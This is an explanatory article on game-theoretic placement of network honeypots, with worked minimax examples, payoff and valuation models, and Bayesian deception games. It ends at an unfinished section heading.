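# Zero-sum games for placing honeypots

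## Honeypots and the game theory needed to place them

A honeypot is a fake computer system that a defender puts on a network so that intruders attack it instead of a real one. It has no legitimate use, and the defender records everything that happens on it. Honeypots are one kind of decoy; others include invented user accounts, files and passwords. (The *honeypot* entry from NIST, the US standards agency, uses the word more loosely and includes a single file on a server.) Defenders have used honeypots since at least the 1980s, according to *SoK*, a research review by Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025). Intruders know that honeypots exist, so the defender's best disguise for one depends on what the intruder expects, and the intruder's best target depends on what the defender is likely to have done. Game theory is the mathematics of choices that depend on each other in this way.

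Honeypots are informative because they have no legitimate use. Ordinary network logs mix a little hostile activity with an enormous amount of innocent activity, and separating the two is slow and difficult. *Gotta catch 'em all* (2021), a paper on how attackers recognise honeypots, notes that almost all activity on a honeypot is hostile, since benign users have no reason to contact one. An attack on a honeypot also takes up time the intruder could have spent on a real server, and it shows the defender which security holes to patch.

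Honeypots differ in how much an intruder can do on them. A low-interaction honeypot is a simple program that gives canned replies. It takes few resources to run and gives an intruder no real system to take over, but it responds wrongly to commands its author did not foresee. A high-interaction honeypot is usually a real machine running real software, which makes it more convincing but riskier, because an intruder who captures it controls a working computer. Programs such as Cowrie fall between the two. Cowrie imitates a remote login session in some detail while restricting what the visitor can do.

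Believable honeypots have been scarce because they are expensive. *Case Studies of Network Defense with Attack Graph Games* (Durkota, Lisý and colleagues, 2016) lists hardware, software and administrators' time among the costs. Someone also has to fake user activity and network traffic, or the machine looks abandoned.

Cheap honeypots are easy to detect. Bridges and colleagues describe a study in which Morishita and co-workers wrote 20 signatures for the default replies of open-source honeypots, scanned the internet with them and found more than 19,000 honeypots. Other signs of a honeypot include a small household device that appears to run several databases and a server with too little memory for the machine it imitates.

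Large language models have made realistic honeypots cheaper. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) had inexpensive models impersonate 16 web applications and tested them against AI hacking agents. The agents sent an average of 78.5 requests per visit, against 30.7 to rule-based honeypots, and in most set-ups they recognised the honeypot well under 40% of the time. The replies came from a model rather than a real system, so there was nothing to capture. Running costs still matter, so *HydraPoT* (Saengtong, Janpuangtong and colleagues, 2026) sends an intruder's simple commands to Cowrie or a small local model and keeps a large cloud model for the hard ones. This cut the operating cost by a factor of 3.7, with replies nearly as realistic as those from the cloud model alone.

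The assumption that honeypots are scarce therefore holds less well in 2026 than it did ten years ago. If it failed completely, a defender could hide each real server among thousands of perfect fakes, and the placement problem would disappear. But convincing fakes still take resources, and Bridges and colleagues expect an intelligent adversary to see through simulation eventually.

### An intruder who expects fakes

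Píbil, Lisý and colleagues (2012), in *Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Honeypot Allocation in Computer Networks*, give a small example of the difficulty. A network has two real servers, worth 4 and 3 to an attacker, and the defender has one honeypot that can imitate a server of any value. If the honeypot looks worth 5, a naive attacker who scans the network will attack it. An attacker who has heard of honeypots may find that value suspicious and attack the real server worth 4 instead. The defender can foresee this and make the honeypot look worth 4, but the attacker can foresee that too, and neither can settle on a choice this way because the other can always reason one step further.

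The suspicion that a system might be a honeypot is of some use to the defender even when nobody touches the honeypot. Bridges and colleagues note that an intruder who might be facing a decoy has reason to check before using a valuable or secret technique, and to try less valuable, well-known attacks first, both of which slow the attack.

Game theory avoids the regress by assuming that the intruder will eventually work out the defender's habits, whatever they are, and calculating how well the defender can do in that case.

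### A game small enough to solve by hand

Suppose a defender runs two servers, one visibly worth 1 and the other visibly worth 2. The defender can secretly swap exactly one of them for a honeypot that looks identical, moving the real server out of reach. The intruder sees a 1 and a 2, knows that one of them is fake, and attacks one. Hitting a real server earns its value and hitting the fake earns nothing. Whatever the intruder gains the defender loses, which makes this a zero-sum game. The payoffs to the intruder are:

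| | Defender fakes the 2 | Defender fakes the 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder attacks the 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Intruder attacks the 2 | 0 | 2 |

Karlin and Peres (2015) use the same table in *Game Theory, Alive* for a game about gold coins hidden in one hand or the other.

A best response is the choice with the highest payoff for a player, given what the other player does. If the defender always fakes the 2, the intruder's best response is to attack the 1. The defender's best response to that is to fake the 1, but then the intruder's best response is to attack the 2. The defender then does better to fake the 2 again, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

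The defender does better by choosing at random with fixed probabilities, which is called a mixed strategy. Let *p* be the probability that the defender fakes the 2. If the intruder attacks the 1, the defender loses 1 whenever the 2 is the fake, so the expected loss (the average weighted by probability) is *p*. If the intruder attacks the 2, the expected loss is 2(1 − *p*). The defender cannot know which attack is coming, and so considers the larger of the two expected losses.

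| Probability of faking the 2 | Expected loss if the intruder attacks the 1 | Expected loss if the intruder attacks the 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The worst case is smallest when the two attacks cause the same expected loss, at *p* = 2(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 2/3 and an expected loss of 2/3. This is the defender's minimax strategy, which minimizes the largest expected loss any attacker can cause. Randomizing is not enough by itself, since a fair coin leaves a worst case of 1, the same as faking the 2 every time.

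The intruder can do the same calculation. Someone who attacks the 1 with probability *q* expects *q* if the 2 is fake and 2(1 − *q*) if the 1 is fake. The guaranteed expected gain is largest at *q* = 2/3, where it is again 2/3, so the intruder should attack the less valuable server two times in three. This fits the instinct that the more valuable server may be too good to be true, but the intruder should still attack it sometimes. If the intruder never did, the defender could fake the 1 every time and lose nothing.

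The two answers agree, and this is a general fact. Without randomness, the intruder in this game can guarantee only 0 and the defender can only cap the loss at 1, which leaves a gap. Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved that mixed strategies close the gap in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many choices. Write *a*ᵢⱼ for the payoff when the attacker picks row *i* and the defender picks column *j*, and let *x* and *y* be their mixed strategies. The minimax theorem is then

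$$\max_x \min_y \sum_{i,j} x_i\, a_{ij}\, y_j \;=\; V \;=\; \min_y \max_x \sum_{i,j} x_i\, a_{ij}\, y_j$$

The number *V* is the value of the game, here 2/3. The two optimal strategies form a Nash equilibrium, a pair in which each is a best response to the other. In the example, if the defender fakes the 2 two times in three, the intruder gets 2/3 on average from either target and gains nothing by switching. Karlin and Peres prove that in zero-sum games the Nash equilibria are exactly the pairs of optimal strategies, so people who study these games often use the two ideas interchangeably.

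The guarantee holds whether or not the intruder is clever, and even if the intruder knows the defender's probabilities, provided the result of the actual draw stays secret. But it applies only to the defender's average loss. When both sides play optimally, the defender loses nothing with probability 4/9, 1 with probability 4/9, and 2 with probability 1/9. Against a naive intruder who always attacks the 2, the minimax defender still loses 2/3 on average, whereas a defender who always faked the 2 would lose nothing.

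Larger games need a computer, which usually solves them by linear programming. A linear program is the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum of unknown quantities, subject to a list of inequalities between such sums. One example is the defender's problem above, which is to make *v* as small as possible subject to *p* ≤ *v*, 2(1 − *p*) ≤ *v* and 0 ≤ *p* ≤ 1.

The lecture notes in Brown University's *Game Theory* prove the minimax theorem using linear programming, and the proof constructs an optimal strategy for each player. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, argues that von Neumann had not yet connected the theorem with linear inequalities in 1928, and that his 1944 proof was completely different from his 1928 one.

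The two-server game leaves out the fact that a defender usually knows which real systems are on the network and the intruder does not. Using this private knowledge can reveal it. In an example from Karlin and Peres, a fair coin decides which of two payoff tables applies. Only one player sees the coin, but she must move openly before her opponent does. If she picks the better row for whichever table came up, the opponent infers the coin from her move and holds her to an average of 1.5, compared with 2.5 if she ignores the coin. A defender who always chooses the best disguises for the real network runs the same risk, because an intruder who knows the rule can infer the real network from the disguises.

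### From mislabelled boxes to fake servers

Mathematicians studied this combination of private knowledge and false appearances well before anyone applied it to networks. Mark Thompson invented a deception game and discussed it in his 1970 Harvard undergraduate thesis, and Joel Spencer published its unsolved case as an open problem in 1973. Lee (1993) solved that case in *On a Deception Game with Three Boxes*.

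In the game, one player looks at several numbers, each drawn at random between −1 and 1, puts each in its own box, and labels the boxes. Every label must be true except one, which may be a lie. The other player reads the labels, picks a box and receives the number inside. Picking blindly earns 0 on average, and honest labels would let the player do better. The question is whether allowing one lie makes all the labels useless.

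It does with two boxes, since the liar can write the same number on both. Lee showed that it also does with three. One of his strategies for the liar flips the sign of one number, with probabilities chosen so that all three boxes are worth the same on average, whatever the labels turn out to be. As in the two-server game, the opponent then has no reason to prefer any choice.

With four or more boxes, one lie is not enough to make the labels useless. Suppose the boxes hold values close to −1, −1, 1 and 1. The liar can relabel one bad box as good, but two of the three boxes that look good still are, so picking one of those three at random earns about 1/3 on average. Whether the labels carry any information depends on the amount of deception relative to the amount of truth.

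A honeypot deceives somewhat differently, because the defender adds a worthless machine instead of relabelling a real one. *Deception in Honeynets* (Garg and Grosu, 2007) models this as an extensive game of imperfect information, in which the moves form a tree and a player may not know which branch play has reached. The defender distributes real servers and honeypots over a set of network addresses. All the machines look alike to the attacker, so the solution is for the defender to place them at random and the attacker to pick at random. Letting the attacker run a test first changes little, because in this model the defender decides what the test reports, and a sensible attacker ignores it. In *A Game Theoretic Investigation of Deception in Network Security* (Carroll and Grosu, 2011), the defender can disguise honeypots as normal systems and can also disguise normal systems as honeypots to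 scare intruders off.

Over the same years, another group of researchers applied game theory to guards and patrols. An airport has more entrances than it can watch, some entrances are more important than others, and an adversary may study the guards' routine before acting. The answer is again a weighted random schedule. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, mention two such systems, ARMOR for security at Los Angeles airport and PROTECT for patrol routes in the port of Boston. Security agencies use such programs daily, according to the review *Physical security to cybersecurity*.

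Kiekintveld, Lisý and Píbil (2015), in *Game-theoretic Foundations for the Strategic Use of Honeypots in Network Security*, treat honeypots as a limited resource, broadly like guards. Unlike a guard, who can deter an attacker by being seen, a honeypot diverts an attack only if the attacker mistakes it for a real system, so the defender has to choose its appearance as well as its location.

The 2012 paper by Píbil, Lisý, Kiekintveld, Bošanský and Pěchouček combined these lines of work. Its main advance on Garg and Grosu was to let systems differ in value, as they do on real networks, where a customer database matters more than a desktop machine. When values differ, choosing uniformly at random is no longer optimal for either side, and the defender must decide which kind of server each honeypot should imitate. Píbil and colleagues acknowledged that one side's gain is not always the other's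 loss. They still modelled the conflict as zero-sum because such games are faster to solve and the solution guarantees a minimum expected payoff against any opponent, rational or not.

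## What a system is worth and what the defender wants

To calculate a defender's expected loss, one must first assign a value to each system on the network. Píbil and colleagues assume that every server belongs to one of a few tiers of importance. Systems in the same tier look alike to the attacker and share one value, which is both what the attacker gains and what the owner loses when an attack succeeds. Their experiments use four tiers, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. A honeypot also appears to belong to a tier, because the defender builds it to imitate the machines in that tier, but it holds nothing of value.

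The standard payoff rule is the one from the two-server game. The attacker gains the value of a real system, the defender loses the same amount, and attacking a honeypot gains nothing. So if a system looks worth *w* and is fake with probability *f*, the attacker gains *w*(1 − *f*) on average by attacking it.

The rule covers only a single attack on one system, in which the attacker gets either everything or nothing. It also requires the attacker to value each system exactly as much as the defender does, which is often not the case. The defender gets no credit for catching attackers, although that is the usual reason for running a honeypot.

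That last omission causes some confusion about the defender's goal. Píbil and colleagues say they ask how valuable honeypots should look if the defender wants to maximize the probability that a rational attacker hits one. But in the game they solve, the defender tries to minimize the value the attacker gets, as Pawlick and colleagues correctly state in their survey.

If every system has the same value *w*, reducing the expected loss is the same as raising the hit rate, because the expected loss is *w* times the chance that the attacker misses the honeypot. When values differ, the expected loss also depends on which system the attacker hits instead. A defender who catches half of all attackers but loses a database worth 4 to the rest has an expected loss of 2. A defender who catches only a third of them but loses a desktop worth 1 to the rest has an expected loss of 0.67.

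### Three systems, one of them fake

Suppose three systems look worth 5, 4 and 3, and the defender secretly chooses which one is fake. The attacker knows that exactly one is fake and attacks one of the three. (Defenders can seldom rearrange their real systems like this, and usually choose only what to add to them.)

Let the defender fake the 5, the 4 and the 3 with probabilities *f*₅, *f*₄ and *f*₃, which add up to 1. As with two servers, the worst case is smallest when every attack pays the same amount *V* on average:

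$$5(1-f_5) \;=\; 4(1-f_4) \;=\; 3(1-f_3) \;=\; V$$

The chance that a system is real is then *V* divided by its value. In other words, it is inversely proportional to the value. Two of the three systems are always real, so the three chances add up to 2, which fixes *V*:

$$V \;=\; \frac{2}{\tfrac15+\tfrac14+\tfrac13} \;=\; 2.553$$

The system worth 5 is real with probability 0.511, the one worth 4 with probability 0.638 and the one worth 3 with probability 0.851. So the defender fakes them with probabilities 0.489, 0.362 and 0.149, respectively.

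If the defender fakes a system, the attacker loses what they would have earned there on average, which is the system's value times the probability of attacking it. The attacker wants this product to be the same for all three systems, since otherwise the defender would fake the one where it is largest. The probabilities of attack are therefore also inversely proportional to value: 0.255 for the system worth 5, 0.319 for the one worth 4 and 0.426 for the one worth 3. This guarantees the attacker 2.553 on average, which matches the defender's figure, as the minimax theorem requires.

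When both play this way, the attacker hits the fake 30.4% of the time. An attacker who chose among the three with equal probability would hit it 33.3% of the time. The defender who minimizes losses catches slightly fewer attackers than that because the best attacker favors the least valuable system, which the defender seldom fakes.

A defender who cares only about hits should make each system fake with probability 1/3. Any other mix makes some system fake less than a third of the time, and an attacker who wants to avoid capture would attack that one. Equal probabilities guarantee a 33.3% hit rate whatever the attacker does. But an attacker who wants value then attacks the system worth 5 and gains 5 × 2/3 = 3.33 on average, about 31% more than under the loss-minimizing mix.

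| Defender's plan | Fake the 5 | Fake the 4 | Fake the 3 | Most an attacker can take, on average | Lowest hit rate an attacker can arrange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize the expected loss | 0.489 | 0.362 | 0.149 | 2.553 | 14.9% |
| Maximize the hit rate | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 3.333 | 33.3% |
| Always fake the 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0% |

The last column matters to anyone who runs honeypots mainly to study intruders. The loss-minimizing mix guarantees a capture rate of only 14.9%, because all three systems give the attacker the same expected payoff and a cautious attacker can always attack the one worth 3.

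Some systems are not worth faking at all. Suppose the values are 5, 4 and 1. The same formula gives *V* = 2/(1/5 + 1/4 + 1) = 1.379, but the 1 would then have to be real with probability 1.379, which is impossible. The defender should always keep the 1 real and fake one of the other two. Only one of those two is then real, so *V* = 1/(1/5 + 1/4) = 2.222, and the defender fakes the 5 with probability 5/9 and the 4 with probability 4/9. An attacker can take the 1 with certainty, but gains only 1 by doing so. If the other two systems are worth 5 and 4, the defender should sometimes fake a third only if it is worth more than 2.222.

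### Adding a prize for captures

Píbil and colleagues mention that an attacker who hits a honeypot may be penalized for revealing their methods, but their formal payoff for a hit is zero. Other models assign a nonzero payoff. In *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025), an attack on a honeypot gives the defender a positive return and the attacker a loss, because the real system is unharmed and the defender collects information. A honeypot that seems more active gives a larger return because it gathers more information, but it also costs more to run.

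The three-system game can take in a prize with one extra term. Let the defender gain *g* for each capture and the attacker lose *g*, which keeps the game zero-sum. Attacking a system that looks worth *w* now pays *w*(1 − *f*) − *gf* on average. Setting this equal to *V* for all three systems and rearranging gives

$$1-f \;=\; \frac{V+g}{w+g}$$

The chances of being real still add up to 2, so with *g* = 1, *V* = 2/(1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4) − 1 = 2.243, where *V* is now the expected loss after subtracting the prizes.

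| Prize *g* | Fake the 5 | Fake the 4 | Fake the 3 | Expected loss, net of prizes | Most damage by an attacker who ignores capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.489 | 0.362 | 0.149 | 2.553 | 2.553 |
| 1 | 0.459 | 0.351 | 0.189 | 2.243 | 2.703 |
| 5 | 0.405 | 0.339 | 0.256 | 0.950 | 2.975 |
| 20 | 0.361 | 0.334 | 0.305 | −4.019 | 3.196 |

As the prize grows, the differences between 5, 4 and 3 matter less, and the answer approaches equal probabilities. A defender can therefore use *g* to set how much hits count relative to losses, from zero for someone who cares only about losses to a very large number for someone who cares only about hits. The last column shows that with a larger prize, more damage can be done by an attacker who does not mind being caught, perhaps because the attack came from a disposable machine.

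A negative loss means that the attacker loses on average. In this example, that happens once the prize exceeds about 7.9, and an attacker who is free to leave would then do so. Relying on this would be rash, because the zero-sum form makes the defender's gain from a capture equal to the intruder's loss, while in practice the defender may well learn a lot from a capture that does the intruder almost no harm.

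Several recent models make the payoffs proportional to the value of the system. *Honeypot Allocation for Cyber Deception in Dynamic Tactical Networks* (2023) sets one number for the defender's reward when the attacker hits a honeypot and another for the attacker's gain from getting past. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (Sayed, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) multiplies both numbers by the value of the machine. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Best Response* that a capture is worth more when the attacker was after something more valuable.

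The simplest rule of this kind appears in *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025), where the defender gains a system's value on a catch, minus the cost of the honeypot, and loses the value otherwise. If we leave out the cost and make the attacker lose whatever the defender gains, this rule gives probabilities of 0.372, 0.340 and 0.287 in the 5, 4, 3 game, and the defender's expected loss is 1.277. If the defender gained twice the value on a catch, the three probabilities would be equal and the attacker would average zero. A reward about as large as the system's value therefore removes most of the reason to treat the tiers differently, so the modeller's choice to include one determines much of the answer.

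The cost of the honeypots is less of a problem. If the defender has a fixed number of them and each costs the same, every plan has the same total cost, so cost doesn't affect which plan is best. It matters when the defender is also deciding how many to buy, or when imitating a database costs more than imitating a desktop. Oddly, the zero-sum versions count any money the defender spends as a gain for the attacker.

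### The same arithmetic for guards

Replacing "fake" with "guarded" turns the three-system game into a standard problem of assigning guards to targets. In *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*, Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009) give each target four payoffs: the defender's and the attacker's, with and without a guard. In their example, an attack on a guarded target gives the defender 5 and the attacker −10, and an attack on an unguarded one gives the defender −20 and the attacker 30. These payoffs are not zero-sum, but the attacker loses by attacking a guarded target and gains by attacking an unguarded one, as with fake and real systems in a honeypot game with a capture penalty.

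Lerma, Kreinovich and Kiekintveld (2011), in *Linear-Time Resource Allocation in Security Games with Identical Fully Protective Resources*, solve the case where a guard protects a target completely and a caught attacker gets zero. With *m* guards and *k* targets worth guarding, the attacker's expected gain is

$$q \;=\; \frac{k-m}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} 1/w_i}$$

Each target worth more than *q* gets a guard with probability 1 − *q*/*w*, and the rest get none. With one guard, targets worth 5, 4 and 3 again give *q* = 2.553, and replacing the 3 with a 1 gives *q* = 2.222. A more general formula allows a penalty for being caught, and it reduces to the formula with the capture prize when the penalty is *g* at every target.

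The only hard part is finding *k*, the number of targets worth guarding. If *k* is too small, *q* is below the value of some unguarded target, and if *k* is too large, *q* is above the value of some guarded one. Lerma and colleagues find the right *k* by repeatedly splitting the undecided targets at their median value and discarding half, so the whole calculation takes time proportional to the number of targets.

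Using one probability per target also avoids having to list every possible schedule. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues note that 10 guards can be assigned to 100 targets in 1.7 × 10¹³ ways. Their intended application was scheduling air marshals on the roughly 29,000 flights that US airlines flew each day.

### Where the numbers come from

The analysis so far takes the values as given. The solution depends only on their ratios, so 50, 40 and 30 lead to the same probabilities as 5, 4 and 3. But adding a constant to every value changes the probabilities. Values of 6, 5 and 4 lead to the same probabilities as 5, 4 and 3 with a capture prize of 1, which follows from the formula for the prize. An organisation that has only ranked its assets as high, medium and low therefore lacks the information to play the game and has to invent the ratios.

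Moderate errors in the ratios do moderate harm. If the defender uses estimated values, an attacker who knows the true ones can expect *V* times the ratio of the target's true value to its estimated value. A system worth 10% more than the defender thought raises the worst-case loss by 10%. If the system valued at 3 is really worth 6, the attacker can expect 5.11 instead of 2.553. If every estimate could be too low by the same percentage, the loss-minimizing mix is still the best one, because every mix's worst-case loss grows by the same factor. A defender with no idea of the values can use equal probabilities, which don't depend on them.

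The values in published models are often uncertain by much more than 10%. Rahman and colleagues say it is nearly impossible for the two sides to share an exact model of the game, including its payoffs. Many modellers simply pick numbers. In *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies*, the machines the attacker is trying to reach are worth 100 each, and the machines in between get random values from 10 to 50. That is reasonable for testing an algorithm, which was the paper's purpose, but a defender can't use such values to decide what to build. Real valuations exist but tend to stay secret. For example, Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues note that the US government's method for assessing the risk to each flight is not public.

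*From Reconnaissance to Response* (Hossain and Calboreanu, 2026) lists "Arbitrary Utility Matrices" as a major drawback of earlier deception games, including Carroll and Grosu's, because their payoffs are abstract constants with no connection to vulnerability scores or money.

Vulnerability scores are the most common substitute. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. *Coordinated Multi-Domain Deception* (Sayed, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses it to value decoys that imitate systems with eight known flaws, in a game that is not zero-sum. Each value is the flaw's overall score multiplied by the estimated chance of exploiting it, minus a term for failed attempts, rescaled so that the eight values run from 1 to 10. The paper calculates the values with both version 2 and version 3 of CVSS. A flaw in Microsoft SharePoint, a document-sharing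 program, is worth 6.79 to the attacker under version 2 and 1.0 under version 3. For the same network and flaws, the recommended strategy spreads the decoys over six flaws under version 2, with 9% of the probability on SharePoint, but over only three under version 3, with none on SharePoint.

The rescaling also distorts the values by changing their ratios. For example, it turns 5, 4 and 3 into 10, 5.5 and 1. A defender who solves the zero-sum game with the rescaled numbers never fakes the system worth 3, so an attacker can take it with certainty, and the defender loses 3 instead of 2.553. *Beyond Best Response* uses the same valuation method and also depends on two constants chosen by hand, which make a failed attack worth 5 to the defender on a computer system and 8 on a physical device.

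A more basic objection is that CVSS was never meant to measure what a system is worth. FIRST, the association of security teams that owns the standard, headed a section of its version 3.1 user guide "CVSS Measures Severity, not Risk". A flaw has the same base score on a server that holds the canteen menu as on one that holds the payroll. Mell, Spring and colleagues write in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* that the score rests on human expert opinion, and that critics have questioned unintuitive features of the equation that the specification does not justify. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has moved away from relying on the score. In September it ended its weekly bulletin of scored flaws, in line with a directive telling federal agencies to set priorities by evidence of exploitation and exposure rather than severity scores alone (CISA, 2026).

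Hossain and Calboreanu address this by combining CVSS with FAIR, which simulates how often a loss might occur and how large it might be in dollars. They apply the combination to the 2023 attack on MGM Resorts, the casino company, and use CVSS to estimate that the attacker has a 73.9% chance of getting in. Over 10,000 simulated years, the average annual loss is $92.58 million, and the loss exceeds $122 million in one year in twenty.

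Dollars at least have meaningful ratios, but these figures are shaky. The simulation's input ranges come from the attack it is supposed to assess. The annual loss already includes the chance that an attacker gets in, and the calculation of the defender's payoff multiplies by it again. The paper uses $15 million as the cost of containing an attack, which is the estimated ransom that another casino company, Caesars, paid that year. It acknowledges that a real catastrophe could be far worse than its loss curve allows. The method also produces one figure for a whole company, whereas a defender placing honeypots needs to know how much more a customer database is worth than a mail server.

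## Hiding a honeypot among real systems the attacker does not fully know

In the three-system game, the defender could choose which system was fake. In the Honeypot Selection Game of Píbil and colleagues, the real systems are fixed and the defender only decides what to add. The game has *n* real systems, *k* honeypots and a set *D* of possible values, and it runs as follows:

1. Chance draws a configuration, which is the list of values of the *n* real systems. Each possible configuration *x* has a probability *p*(*x*), and these probabilities make up the prior.
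2. The defender sees the configuration and gives each of the *k* honeypots a value from *D*.
3. The attacker sees the display, which lists all *n* + *k* apparent values in no meaningful order.
4. The attacker attacks one system, and the payoffs follow the standard rule.

Both sides know *n*, *k*, *D* and the prior before play begins. Only the defender knows the configuration.

The random draw is a modelling device that represents the attacker's uncertainty, not how companies choose their servers. An attacker who has broken into many similar companies has some idea of how often they run one valuable database, or three, or none, and the prior expresses that idea as probabilities.

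Systems in the same tier look alike, so the attacker effectively chooses a tier. If *s* displayed systems look worth *w* and *r* of them are real, attacking one of them earns *wr*/*s* on average. The attacker does not know *r* and has to estimate it from the prior and the defender's likely actions.

### If the attacker knows the real systems

Suppose the attacker in the earlier example, which has one honeypot and two real servers worth 4 and 3, already knows both values for certain.

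| Honeypot looks worth | Display | Best attack | Loss to an attacker who knows the real values | Loss to a naive attacker who goes for the highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5, 4, 3 | the 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4, 4, 3 | the 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4, 3, 3 | the 4 | 4 | 4 |

An attacker who knows the network recognises a honeypot disguised as a 5 and attacks the 4, as if there were no honeypot. The best disguise is a second 4. Attacking a 4 then yields 2 on average, so the attacker chooses the 3 instead. The honeypot reduces the defender's loss from 4 to 3, although a rational attacker never touches it.

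Randomizing does not help the defender here, because each disguise produces a different display and the attacker sees the display before choosing a target. A defender who mixes the three disguises loses a weighted average of 4, 3 and 4, which cannot be lower than 3. Randomizing worked in the two-server game because the intruder saw the same thing whichever server was fake.

To do better, the defender needs displays that more than one configuration could have produced, which is possible only if the attacker is unsure what the real systems are.

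### One real system and one honeypot

Píbil and colleagues illustrate the game with its smallest interesting case. There is one real system, worth 1 or 2 with equal probability, and one honeypot that can look worth 1 or 2. Four situations can arise:

| Real system | Honeypot looks worth | Display | Attacker's gain from a 1 | Attacker's gain from a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2 | – |
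| 1 | 2 | 1, 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2, 2 | – | 1 |

The two middle situations look identical to the attacker, so they belong to the same information set, which is a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart when choosing a move. A player has to use the same strategy throughout an information set, because changing strategy between situations would require knowing which one had arisen. The attacker has three information sets, one for each display, and the defender has two, one for each value of the real system.

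Let *a* be the probability that the defender shows a 2 beside a real 1, and *b* the probability that the defender shows a 1 beside a real 2. The display 1, 1 then arises with probability (1 − *a*)/2 and costs 1/2 on average. The display 2, 2 arises with probability (1 − *b*)/2 and costs 1. When the display is 1, 2, the attacker can attack the 1, which adds *a*/2 to the overall expected loss, or the 2, which adds *b*. A rational attacker picks whichever is larger, so the total is

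$$\frac{1-a}{4}+\frac{1-b}{2}+\max\!\left(\frac a2,\;b\right)\;=\;\frac34+\frac12\left|\frac a2-b\right|$$

Without a honeypot, the defender would lose 1.5 on average. Always showing a 2 (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) reduces the loss to 1. The minimum is 0.75, and the defender reaches it whenever *b* is half of *a*.

The attacker can guarantee the same 0.75 by tossing a coin to choose between the two systems, which earns half the real system's value on average whatever the defender does. So 0.75 is the value of the game.

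Many different strategies satisfy *b* = *a*/2. The simplest is to copy the real system every time (*a* = *b* = 0), so the attacker sees two identical systems and can't tell which is real. At the other extreme (*a* = 1, *b* = 1/2), the defender always shows a 2 beside a real 1, and copies a real 2 only half the time. A display of a 1 and a 2 then arises from a real 1 with probability 1/2 and from a real 2 with probability 1/4, so the 2 is real one time in three. Attacking the 2 earns 2 × 1/3 on average, and attacking the 1 earns 1 × 2/3, so the attacker gains nothing by preferring either.

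This way of updating beliefs is Bayes' rule, which much newer models also use. Pan, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games*, study a zero-sum game in which chance picks the asset that matters from a known prior and only the defender learns which one it is. Over several steps, the defender allocates resources to the true asset or to decoys, while the attacker watches, updates by Bayes' rule and moves towards a target. Resources spent on decoys leave the true asset less protected, so the defender deceives only when confusing the attacker helps more than the lost protection hurts. In the honeypot game, deception requires no such trade-off, and the attacker observes only once.

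When there is one real system, copying it is the defender's best strategy for any number of honeypots. If the defender makes *k* copies, the attacker hits the real system with probability 1/(*k* + 1). An attacker who chooses among all the systems at random does equally well against any other disguise, so the value of the game is the average value of the real system divided by *k* + 1. In the example, a second honeypot cuts the loss from 0.75 to 0.5, and a third to 0.375.

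### When the prior is wrong

The strategies that reach 0.75 are equally good only if the real system is worth 2 exactly half the time. Let *h* be the true probability that it is worth 2, and suppose the attacker knows *h* and the defender's strategy. The same calculation gives an expected loss of

$$\frac{1+h}{2}+\frac12\,\bigl|(1-h)\,a-2h\,b\bigr|$$

The first term is the value of the game and the second is the loss from a poor strategy. Copying makes the second term zero for every *h*.

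| Defender's strategy | Loss if *h* = 0.1 | Loss if *h* = 0.5 | Loss if *h* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the real system | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Show a 2 beside a 1, copy a 2 half the time | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| Always show a 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always show a 1 | 0.65 | 1.25 | 1.85 |
| Best possible | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

A defender who planned for equal chances and chose the second strategy loses 1.35 when *h* is 0.9, which is 42% more than necessary. This happens because when the attacker sees a 1 and a 2, the 2 is now real 82% of the time, so the attacker takes it. Always showing a 2 is never the best strategy in the table, but it loses exactly 1 whatever the prior is, so it beats the second strategy when *h* is 0.9.

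The harm depends on the attacker knowing the chances better than the defender does. An attacker who also believed they were equal would have no reason to prefer either system on a mixed display. If this attacker happened to pick the 1 every time, the defender would lose only 0.55. So when the prior is wrong, the loss from the second strategy depends on the attacker, whereas copying loses 0.95 against every attacker.

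Copying also protects defenders individually. The 0.75 is an average over companies whose system is worth 1 and companies whose system is worth 2, but each defender owns only one of these networks. A defender who copies loses 0.5 if its system is worth 1, and 1 if its system is worth 2. Under the second strategy, an attacker who always goes for the 2 would take nothing from a defender whose system is worth 1, but 1.5 from a defender whose system is worth 2.

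In general, when games are solved this way, equally optimal strategies can perform differently in practice because some take advantage of an opponent's mistakes and others do not. Čermák, Bošanský and Lisý, in *Practical Performance of Refinements of Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games*, compared the best and worst equilibrium strategies against imperfect opponents, including a model of human error. The gap was significant, and the strategies selected by standard rules for choosing among equilibria came close to the best.

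Those rules would not help in the one-system game, because they select strategies that exploit the attacker's mistakes. If the prior is right, every strategy with *b* = *a*/2 loses exactly 0.75 to every attacker, however badly the attacker plays. These strategies differ only when the prior is wrong, so the defender has to check that case separately.

### Two real systems

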